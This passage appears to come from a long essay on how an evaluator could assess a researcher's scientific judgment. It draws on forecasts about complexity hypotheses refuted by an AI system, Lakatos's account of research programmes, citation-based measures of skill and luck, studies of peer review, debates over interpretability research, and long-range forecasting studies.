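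| Williams on SETH (25%) | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 50% on either | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Colleague at 95% on either | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Colleague at 99% on either | 0.98 | 4.61 |

His score on SETH deserves no separate credit, even though it looks excellent. Because SETH implies ETH, his two figures divide the possibilities into three: both true (25%), only ETH true (45%) and both false (30%). The new algorithm showed that both were false. He had given that outcome 30%, and the first colleague had given it 5%, whatever they thought about SETH. The likelihood ratio in Williams's favour is therefore 0.30/0.05, or 6, against the first colleague and 30 against the second. Multiplying in another factor of 15 for SETH would count the same algorithm twice. The correlation formula isn't needed here because the two outcomes are linked by logic.

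The October results settled at least two more entries in his table. One was NSETH, a still stronger hypothesis about how hard it is to prove that a *k*-SAT problem has no solution. Williams gave it 15%, and the algorithm that refutes ETH also refutes it. The other was L ≠ RL, which he gave 5%. RL lies between L and BPL, so a proof that L = BPL also proves that L = RL. He was right, but Aaronson writes that the truth of L = BPL was never in serious doubt, so this entry does not distinguish Williams's judgment from his colleagues'. The four settled entries therefore amount to one surprising outcome. All four statements were also false, so they cannot test the ordering that Williams thought mattered most.

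In an AFP interview carried by The Standard after the refutation, Williams said he "did not fully believe the hypothesis" and felt vindicated. The first remark fairly describes 70% confidence, but "vindicated" fits his view of SETH better than his view of ETH. AFP also interviewed Impagliazzo and Paturi, who were helping Williams organise an independent review of the proofs. Paturi's first reaction was surprise. Impagliazzo was less cheerful than the others and would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thinking.

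It would be unfair to treat Impagliazzo as the colleague at 99%, at least on SETH, which he also helped to propose. According to Williams, he always stresses that its proposers deliberately called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture. They wanted a statement at the edge of what people understood, more debatable than P ≠ NP, that would make others think.

A forecaster with no special insight could have relied on how often famous conjectures fail. If a quarter or a fifth of them do (figures chosen purely for illustration), that forecaster would have given ETH a 75% or 80% chance of being true, and the likelihood ratio in favour of Williams's 70% would be only 1.2 or 1.5. If the true rate is near these figures, much of his advantage over a nearly certain colleague came from avoiding overconfidence, which takes less insight than knowing that ETH in particular would fail.

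### His reason for doubting

Williams gave P ≠ NP only an 80% chance because, he told Peterman, researchers keep discovering algorithms that nobody thought possible, whereas the lower bounds they prove are usually the ones the field expected. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time or memory. Williams had also revised his own intuitions so often that he had come to doubt how well he understood computation.

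Fortnow had answered a similar argument in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), a reply to Emanuele Viola, who had announced that he believed P = NP. Fortnow accused such sceptics of picking out the few surprises and ignoring the great majority of theorems that went as expected, which he compared to expecting to win the lottery because other people have. He wrote that the field's major surprises had all come in its first two decades, with none on that level since the early 1990s. He also had another explanation for why researchers prove so few lower bounds, which is that proving a problem hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms, while proving it easy takes only one. Barak had made a philosophical case for trusting the consensus earlier, in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012). He warned that science can have too much scepticism, and that refusing to use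 any evidence short of proof would only slow progress.

The refutation of ETH ended the quiet period that Fortnow described, and it was the kind of surprise one would expect given Williams's reason. Kazuhisa Seto, who designs SAT algorithms in Japan, also believed that SETH was false and won a grant to try to refute it. But he wrote that if asked for his grounds, he would have to admit that he had none and somehow just couldn't believe the hypothesis. His belief turned out to be just as correct as Williams's, and no scoring rule would give Williams extra credit for having an argument.

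If Williams is right about where surprises come from, unexpected results beyond ETH should also mostly show that something is possible. The October results tend to fit this prediction. Aaronson lists a method for multiplying whole numbers that breaks a speed barrier in place since the 1960s, and a summary reprinted in Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) calls this probably the most shocking result of all. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with the right source of answers to consult could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. It can, though Aaronson says most experts expected otherwise. A long-sought lower bound on shallow quantum circuits, however, came out as expected, and many of his colleagues had been closing in on it.

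This pattern may arise partly because researchers who fail for decades to find a fast algorithm tend to conjecture that none exists, and then only an algorithm can prove them wrong. Aaronson also described the surprises after he knew the answers. A proper test would need experts' expectations about many algorithms and many lower bounds, recorded before the results were known, and Williams's table is too short for that.

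The new algorithm leaves open both questions on which Fortnow and Williams publicly disagreed. Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 points too high. Fortnow was even more surprised that Williams gave an 80% chance to another unlikely-sounding equality, NEXP = coNEXP. Under suitable definitions, that equality would mean that every tautology with a simple description has a short proof. The algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, and according to Computational Complexity, a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP would require a far faster method for 3-SAT. An evaluator who now trusted Williams over Fortnow about P ≠ NP would be relying on one related success.

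Williams's disbelief in SETH was also partly a working method. He said in the interview that its truth was "almost irrelevant" to him, because assuming it was false gave him good ideas and his failed attempts to refute it led him to other results. When evaluators score a recorded belief, they treat it as a sincere estimate. But a researcher may have good reasons to hold a belief more firmly than the evidence supports, so evaluators should ask for the estimate separately.

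### Which questions get answers, and whom people remember

OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372 of them, or about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company released no data on which problems the system could not solve. The solved problems are those the system could solve with an average of about three hours of computing each, not a random sample of open questions, so beliefs about them may have been unusually accurate or unusually poor.

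A more specific problem with hardness hypotheses such as ETH is that, for the foreseeable future, they could only be shown false. An algorithm could refute ETH, but proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody was close to doing. Williams joked about the same imbalance in his slides, saying there was no chance that anyone would prove him wrong about SETH in his lifetime.

A track record can be badly distorted when false hypotheses are settled before true ones. Suppose seven of ten hypotheses are true, and AI systems refute the three false ones but nobody can prove the rest. A perfectly calibrated researcher who gave each hypothesis 70% has an average Brier score of 0.49 on the three settled ones, while an overconfident researcher who gave each 0% has a perfect score of 0. If the other seven were then proved, the calibrated researcher's average would improve to 0.21 and the overconfident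 researcher's would worsen to 0.70.

An evaluator can avoid this by asking a dated question, such as how likely it is that someone will refute the hypothesis by the end of 2035. If nobody does, the answer is "no" and the forecast can be scored. But as with the question about probes, the forecast then also depends on how soon anyone will find out.

Sceptics are selected too, so anyone who wants to know whether sceptics of mathematical consensus have good judgment has to count all of them, including those who quietly changed their minds. AFP interviewed Williams as a prominent sceptic, and he was easy to remember because ETH had just been refuted. In 2001 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and some colleagues set out to disprove the Cohen–Lenstra conjectures, a famous set of predictions in number theory, because they saw no real evidence for them. Harvard Gazette's *What it takes to solve math's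 toughest problems* (2026) reports that he eventually admitted defeat and began trying to prove them instead. Viola's belief that P = NP has not yet been proved or disproved.

Some conjectures turned out as their believers expected. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, quantum computers don't need to read enormously less of the data than classical computers. An AI system proved it in November 2026. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) joked that people should listen to him more in future. He also said that most of his colleagues had not believed in such an advantage either, so the proof gives little reason to prefer his judgment to theirs. An evaluator's record needs to include both this case and the one from a month earlier, when the answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's problem went against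 most experts' expectations.

### Faster verdicts where proof is possible

The October results suggest a much quicker way to collect outcomes. An evaluator could ask an enhanced researcher and a group of specialists for probabilities on 1,000 open problems, seal the forecasts, and then have an AI system attempt the problems. At OpenAI's success rate, about 90 would be settled within weeks. By the earlier calculation, a 70% forecaster needs about that many outcomes to have a good chance of being distinguished from a coin-flipper, and collecting them at three a year would take 30 years.

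The evaluator would have to seal the forecasters' answers before anyone tried the problems. Rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture were circulating before its release, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone of their own. A forecast made at that point would reflect the forecaster's contacts more than their mathematical judgment. An enhanced researcher with access to a similar AI system could also run it and report what it found.

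Such a test works because the answer to a mathematical question already follows from the axioms, and finding it takes only thought and computing. No proof can settle a strategic question such as whether halting frontier AI development for ten years would give alignment research enough time, because the answer depends on what governments, companies and researchers do during those years. A faster AI system could analyse the plan in more detail, but an evaluator checking a researcher's belief about it would still have to wait ten years, and would see what happened either with the halt or without it, but not both.

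Even in mathematics, disproving a hypothesis does not settle whether it was a good basis for research. ETH was false, yet it guided research for more than two decades, and Paturi told AFP that this work would not simply disappear. According to Computational Complexity, the hardness results that researchers derived from ETH and SETH may still be true. Whether it was right to devote so many careers to a false hypothesis depends on what the work produced and on what the same people would have found if they had assumed the opposite.

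## Judging researchers by what their agendas produce

Researchers spent years building on ETH and SETH, hypotheses that nobody could prove. An evaluator can judge that choice by what the work produced, whether or not the hypotheses turn out to be true. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a well-known test of this kind around 1970.

### Lakatos's test and the missing time limit

Lakatos assessed whole research programmes rather than single theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains. Members of a programme refuse to give up its hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, they adjust a belt of auxiliary hypotheses instead. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, for example, Newtonians keep Newton's laws and look for another body pulling on it. A failed prediction is therefore not enough to condemn a programme. Lakatos called a programme progressive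 if each new version predicts facts that its earlier versions and its rivals do not, and some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

One of Lakatos's main examples was Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet would return, and it did, about 76 years after he had observed it. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and when it happened in Russia, they explained the failed prediction afterwards.

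This test suits an evaluator who can't follow the reasoning, since anyone can see whether a predicted comet appears. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by Elie Zahar, under which a programme also gets credit for explaining a known fact if its core was not devised to explain it. An evaluator who can't tell how an enhanced researcher arrived at a theory would have to count only new predictions.

Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, and his friend Paul Feyerabend saw a dilemma in this. If funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will sometimes end one that would have recovered. If researchers may carry on, the test never requires anyone to stop, because Lakatos set no time limit on recovery. Feyerabend thought such a test was hardly different from having no rules. Lakatos replied that a philosopher can appraise a programme but should not tell scientists or grant agencies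 what to do about it, and that people may stay in a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures. The encyclopedia entry finds no fuller answer in his letters and considers the problem open.

The reply doesn't help an evaluator decide what to fund. Appraisals can also go out of date quickly. In 1974 Lakatos's student Urbach argued, with Lakatos's encouragement, that explaining group differences in IQ by environment was a degenerating programme compared with explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later Flynn reported large differences between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain. A funder who had acted on Urbach's appraisal would have cut the environmental programme shortly before it overtook the hereditarian one.

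An evaluator can supply the missing time limit by agreeing with the researcher in advance on what new results the agenda should produce and by when. If the results don't arrive in time, that is a reason to move the money, though it doesn't prove the core belief false. The right deadline depends on how much luck there is in research and how long good work takes to show its value. Researchers have measured both, at least for papers.

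### Skill and luck in a scientist's papers

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had been publishing for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years, then shuffled the papers within each career to see whether the order mattered. The shuffled careers looked like the real ones, and a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prizewinning work late in life, after Yale forced him to retire.

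If a researcher writes 50 papers, the best has only a 10% chance of being among the first five. So five unremarkable projects are weak grounds for giving up on someone.

To separate skill from luck, Sinatra and colleagues proposed that the impact of a paper is

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *p* is the potential of the project, which varies from paper to paper by luck, and *Q* is a multiplier that belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In their data, the natural logarithm of *p* had a variance of 0.93 and that of *Q* a variance of only 0.21. Luck therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the variation between papers.

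An evaluator can estimate the logarithm of *Q* by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracting the average for luck. With *n* papers, luck leaves an error in this estimate with a standard deviation of √(0.93/*n*). Suppose a researcher has a true *Q* of 5, about twice the typical value and a level that only about one physicist in fifteen would reach. After five projects, √(0.93/5) is 0.43, so 95% of the time the estimate of *Q* will fall within a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.43), or 2.3, of the true value, between about 2 and nearly 12. The table also gives the chance that a typical colleague, with a *Q* of 2.5, will have the better record after the same number of projects.

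| Projects | Estimate of *Q* is within a factor of | Chance that the colleague looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 31% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 13% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1% |

A physicist can publish twenty papers in a few years, but the papers within an agenda all depend on the same initial bet. An agenda may take five years, so a physicist might complete only five in a career.

The model has some predictive success. When Sinatra and colleagues ranked physicists by *Q*, Nobel laureates came nearer the top than in rankings by total citations or number of papers. The estimates were also fairly stable: for 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, chance could explain the difference between *Q* in the first and second halves of the career. Predictions for individuals were less dependable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated *Q* from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to predict their later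 *h*-index, a citation measure, with a margin of error. The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of scientists, whereas a well-calibrated margin of that width would usually include about 95%.

The model treats the choice of project as pure luck, with every scientist drawing *p* from the same distribution. Yet research taste is supposed to be the ability to choose promising projects. A scientist who consistently chose better ones would get a higher *Q*, but so would a scientist with ordinary taste who had excellent students or a rich university. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how much *Q* depends on education, institution or the size of the field. They also point out that their physicists had all survived many rounds of academic selection.

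*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fits the same model to careers outside science, with consistent results. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) challenges the model, finding that *Q* explains differences between people but not how impact changes within a career, which may include a run of unusually successful work. If such runs are common, a record from before or after one is a poor guide to what a researcher can do now.

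*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) questions whether talent is needed to explain the data. Misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. A simple model of random copying could not explain why some scientists keep producing highly cited papers, but an upgraded version can. If the upgraded model is right, a high *Q* could partly result from how citations spread.

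### What expert ratings predict

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait ten years for citations might ask experts now which proposals are good. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well such judgments predict results, using more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Expert committees had scored the applications, and Li and Agha counted the publications and citations that followed. They compared grants from the same field and year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so that committees got no credit for recognising well-known applicants. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was still associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications.

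*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analyzes only the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores in the top 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything lower. Within this group, the scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

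These results are more consistent than they seem. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. A difference of 44 is clear across a hundred thousand grants but almost undetectable when comparing two. Fang and colleagues also had a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation. An evaluator choosing among an enhanced researcher's proposals would probably face the same problem, because the weak ones would already be gone.

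Machine learning has its own version of this experiment. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran paper selection for NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 24% if they had chosen at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the 2021 organisers repeated the experiment and got much the same result.

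Seven years after the original experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at telling good ones from excellent ones. For accepted papers, citations correlated slightly more strongly with reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact (0.16), and more strongly still with reviewers' confidence (0.25), perhaps because clear writing both reassures reviewers and attracts citations. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

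Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but be wrong about which papers were good.

That warning applies to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most direct study of research taste in AI safety, which tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had given scores at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer.

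Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with the right answer an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model did so 60% of the time. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, researchers had agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Each researcher spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, according to the timetable in Baig and colleagues' paper.

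Baig and colleagues explain that human judgment has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures agreement among researchers rather than how often they were right. Researchers can agree and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues tested language researchers, the majority vote predicted results no better than chance. An enhanced researcher who noticed a flaw that all ten raters had missed would lose marks on TASTE. An evaluator needs somebody to carry out both proposals in each pair and see the results, which would take months or years.

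Citations are at least a delayed outcome, and researchers have used them to test language models' research taste. The models read summaries of 38 reinforcement learning papers and predicted which would gather citations fastest over their first 15 months. They did badly, but nobody gave the task to people, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. Fifteen months is also very early to judge a paper.

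### The longest waits

To find out how late recognition can come, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, examined the citation histories of 22 million papers. For each paper they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year, and added up how far the real history fell below the line:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ).

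Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. *B* is zero for a paper whose citations rise steadily, and very large for one that people ignore for decades and then suddenly cite heavily.

Among the 15 papers with the highest values, the gap between publication and the sudden rise ranged from 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what statisticians now call principal component analysis had the longest gap. Fame did not prevent delay. The gap was 59 years for a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen.

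These are the most extreme cases among millions, so they don't show how long good work usually takes. Most papers' citations peak within a few years of publication, and an evaluator who set a ten-year deadline would misjudge few of them. But Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays, with no clear boundary between the extreme cases and ordinary papers. If an evaluator applies any fixed deadline to enough agendas, some good ones will look like failures.

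Late recognition may also be weak evidence about the author's judgment. For about 80% of the top papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so in many cases researchers in other fields had later found a use for the work. The author deserves credit for a good result, but may not have chosen the problem with such a use in mind.

### By-products of the attack on SETH

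An agenda can also produce useful results while its founding belief remains unproved. Williams thought SETH was probably false, and his slides from a talk in about 2014 give an unusually frank history of his failures to refute it.

In the summer of 2003 he tried to turn satisfiability into the problem of finding a triangle in a network, which computers can do quickly by multiplying matrices. He planned to split the variables into three groups and make one node for every possible setting of each group, so that a triangle would be a complete solution. This failed because a link joins only two nodes, while a condition may involve variables from all three groups. That autumn he realised that the method would work if each condition involved only two variables. This gave him a faster algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them.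 The algorithm solved a problem that Gerhard Woeginger had listed as open in a survey.

In 2010 Williams tried polynomials instead. His new method was much worse than existing ones at solving ordinary satisfiability problems. However, it also worked on a broad class of circuits called ACC⁰, which have a fixed number of layers, and for these it was faster than trying every input. The next day he used this speed-up to prove that ACC⁰ circuits of reasonable size cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Whether they could had been a notorious open question.

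In a third attempt, in 2013, he looked for a faster algorithm for a problem about pairs of vectors. A fast enough one would have refuted SETH. He did not find one that fast, but the same idea gave a faster way to compute the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Researchers had wondered for 40 years whether a speed-up of that size was possible.

By 2014, an evaluator could have called the agenda a success without knowing whether SETH was true. An AI system refuted it 12 years later, but that doesn't show that his own attempts to refute it had been close to succeeding.

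Productivity is also poor evidence for an agenda's founding belief because people with opposite beliefs can count the same work as a success. Between 2005 and 2007, Williams looked for other problems whose faster solution would refute SETH, hoping to solve one of them. He found several such problems but no faster solution to any of them. Someone who believed SETH could read his theorems linking those problems to it as evidence that the problems are hard.

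Lakatos did not mind if a programme solved a different problem from the one it began with, as long as the new problem was at least as interesting. He thought a programme was degenerating when its members solved only problems they had created themselves. He accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this, because Carnap set out to show how facts support scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Deciding which problems are interesting normally takes an expert, but an outsider can see that Woeginger had listed the Max-Cut problem before Williams solved it, and that the shortest-paths question had been open for decades. An evaluator could similarly ask how much of an enhanced researcher's work answers questions that other people had already written down. This would miss the value of any question that only the enhanced researcher had thought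 to ask.

Williams is also an example chosen because he succeeded, and other people have surely spent years on an unpopular belief and produced nothing.

### Two verdicts on mechanistic interpretability

Alignment research has few long-standing problems that outsiders posed and everyone agrees are important. People can therefore disagree about whether the same results show that an agenda has succeeded, as they do with mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defends a strong form of that field's founding belief, that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand.

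AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by critics, describes the returns on more than a decade of interpretability work as "roughly nonexistent". It reviews the main methods in turn. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on, but a 2020 test found that they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. In 2021, researchers studying a language model found a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to a different kind. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

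Supporters know about these disappointments but draw different conclusions. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was optimistic that within five to ten years the field would produce something like an MRI scan for AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* accepts that current methods may never deliver the insights people need, and treats this as a reason to look for better ones. It argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), more than twenty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits list problems the field has yet to solve. Supporters can treat such a list as a plan of work, while critics can see in it how little the field has to show.

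Both sides agree that simple probes beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test. The critics count this as another failure, and they want funders to reduce support and plan as if mechanistic interpretability will not work out. Nanda's team stayed in interpretability but changed its methods and goals. In Lakatos's terms, supporters can give up sparse autoencoders as part of the protective belt and keep the hard core, a move he thought was often reasonable. The programme is progressing if its next methods reveal facts about models that other approaches would not have predicted. Better scores on measures that only interpretability researchers use would look more like Carnap's coloured balls than like progress.

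Both sides have a stake in the question. The essay recommends a rival approach that its own side helped develop, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Anthropic does a lot of interpretability research. An outsider who doesn't know the field could reasonably discount both verdicts, but would then have to judge the output directly, and how much an agenda produces depends on more than good judgment.

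Money and talent are the most obvious confounders. A well-funded agenda full of able people will produce a steady supply of papers even if it was a poor choice, while a better one with three researchers may have little to show. Critics of interpretability say they expected more from it given its talent and millions of dollars in funding. A fair comparison would divide each agenda's results by what went into it, but nobody has a good measure of talent. Fashion also inflates citation counts, because a popular field has more people to cite its papers. The critics suspect that interpretability attracts researchers who like neat explanations, and that enthusiasm among Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers brings it more attention than its results have earned. Influential researchers can also steer money towards the agendas they favour, which helps those agendas look successful.

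We also don't know what the same people would have discovered if they had spent the decade on something else, so even if interpretability has produced little, the alternatives might have produced less.

For small projects, an evaluator could avoid much of this problem with a lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could select the best 20% of applications and fund some of them at random, and New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some grants by lottery. An evaluator could ask an enhanced researcher to rank a large set of proposals in secret, fund some high-ranked and some low-ranked ones at the same level, and assign them to teams at random. The two groups of projects would then have about the same money and talent. Suppose impact varied as much as it did among Sinatra's physicists, and the high-ranked projects typically had twice the impact of the low-ranked ones.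 The evaluator would need about 50 projects of each kind for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and would then have to wait ten years for the citations. Mechanistic interpretability has taken many people more than a decade, so for agendas of that size even five comparisons would be too expensive.

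## Whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long ones

An evaluator can collect many outcomes that arrive within a year, such as experimental results. The outcome of a ten-year agenda or an alignment strategy arrives much later, if at all. An evaluator might therefore give weight to a researcher's opinion on these long-term questions because the researcher is good at questions settled within a year, which assumes that accuracy carries over from one to the other.

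### What a weak correlation does to a strong record

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives an example of how people go wrong with this kind of inference. Julie is about to graduate from university and could read fluently at age four. Most people guess that her average grade is as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to university grades, so the best guess is much closer to a typical student's average.

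The same arithmetic applies to forecasters. Suppose an evaluator measures skill on short and long questions in standard deviations above the average researcher, and the two skills have a correlation *r*. Then

expected long-run skill = *r* × short-run skill.

If *r* is 0.3, someone two standard deviations above average on short questions should be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on long ones. The table shows how much *r* matters for this person, assuming both skills follow bell curves.

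| Correlation | Expected long-run skill | Chance of being below average on long questions | Chance of being at least two standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 42% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 26% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4% | 25% |

The table also assumes that the evaluator knows the person's short-run skill exactly. In the earlier example of thirty yes-or-no questions, skill accounted for only 42% of the variance in scores. A score two standard deviations above average would imply skill about 1.3 standard deviations above average on short questions. If the correlation between short-run and long-run skill were 0.3, the estimate for long questions would fall to 0.4.

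An enhanced researcher might score much higher on short questions, say six standard deviations above average. If the same straight line held that far out, that researcher would score 1.8 standard deviations above average on long questions. About one ordinary researcher in 28 would do at least as well.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one. Calculating it requires scores for the same people on both kinds of question, and an evaluator who started today would get the first twenty-year scores in 2046. Even if the scores contained no luck, the evaluator would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.3 from zero. The evaluator could measure the correlation between one-year and five-year skill sooner and extrapolate, but would have to guess how the correlation changes between five years and twenty.

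### Old forecasts that nobody can score

The wait would be unnecessary if enough people had recorded good long-range forecasts decades ago. Muehlhauser (2019) looked for some on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that makes long-range forecasts about its own work, and reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little from them.

Some forecasts were clear enough to score, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 was less clear, because it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody measured the right thing. One from 1967 was for the number of people aged 14 and older living in the United States in 2000. The researchers who later tried to score it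 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. Usually nobody recorded a simple baseline forecast at the time, such as a continuation of the existing trend, which would have shown whether the questions were easy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the organisers of even the best-known exercises never went back to check the answers, which gave participants little reason to try hard.

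The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these problems, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser thought the ideal would be a series of new experiments, each lasting at least ten years. An evaluator who starts one now can easily avoid the old mistakes, for example by asking ordinary specialists the same questions on the same day as the enhanced researcher and comparing their answers.

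### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which found the overconfidence among pundits mentioned earlier, included a few questions with much longer deadlines. The last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

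Thirteen people had made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 countries or other actors would openly declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a subject if they had worked or published on it. By that standard, 15 of the 47 forecasters were experts on nuclear weapons, and 9 of the 34 who answered the border questions were experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

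| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.023 |
| Borders | Experts | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.038 |

The nuclear experts were clearly better than the others at distinguishing countries that would test a bomb from those that would not. They also beat a baseline that gave every country the true average rate for the period, which nobody could have known beforehand. On questions about borders, both groups beat the baseline, but the experts did no better than the others.

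The nuclear experts' lead over the baseline was larger on the 25-year questions than on the five-year ones. Their Brier score, where lower is better, rose from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, while the baseline's would have risen from about 0.02 to 0.10. Both scores were low at five years because hardly anything had happened by then.

This is limited evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the first two did so within weeks of each other in 1998. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, but adjusting for correlated outcomes would greatly reduce that number. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made it easier to find long-range accuracy by asking easy questions about slow-changing subjects in a calm period of history.

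The study also gives little evidence that short-run skill carries over. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy decays more slowly for forecasters who do well early, but they compare groups on two topics. The evaluator needs the correlation between individuals' scores on short and long questions. With 34 people, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with a true correlation from about zero to 0.6.

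Sometimes a better short-term record makes no difference because both groups give similar long-term forecasts. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The experts scored better because it didn't happen. Over 100 years the two groups gave nearly the same figures, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group to trust would barely change our estimate for the century. A nuclear war in the first ten years would also have reversed the experts' lead on this question, giving them a logarithmic score of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others (lower is better). An evaluator relying on an enhanced researcher's low estimate of some catastrophe would be in a similar position, since the researcher's record would look excellent until the catastrophe happened.

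### When experience produces good intuition

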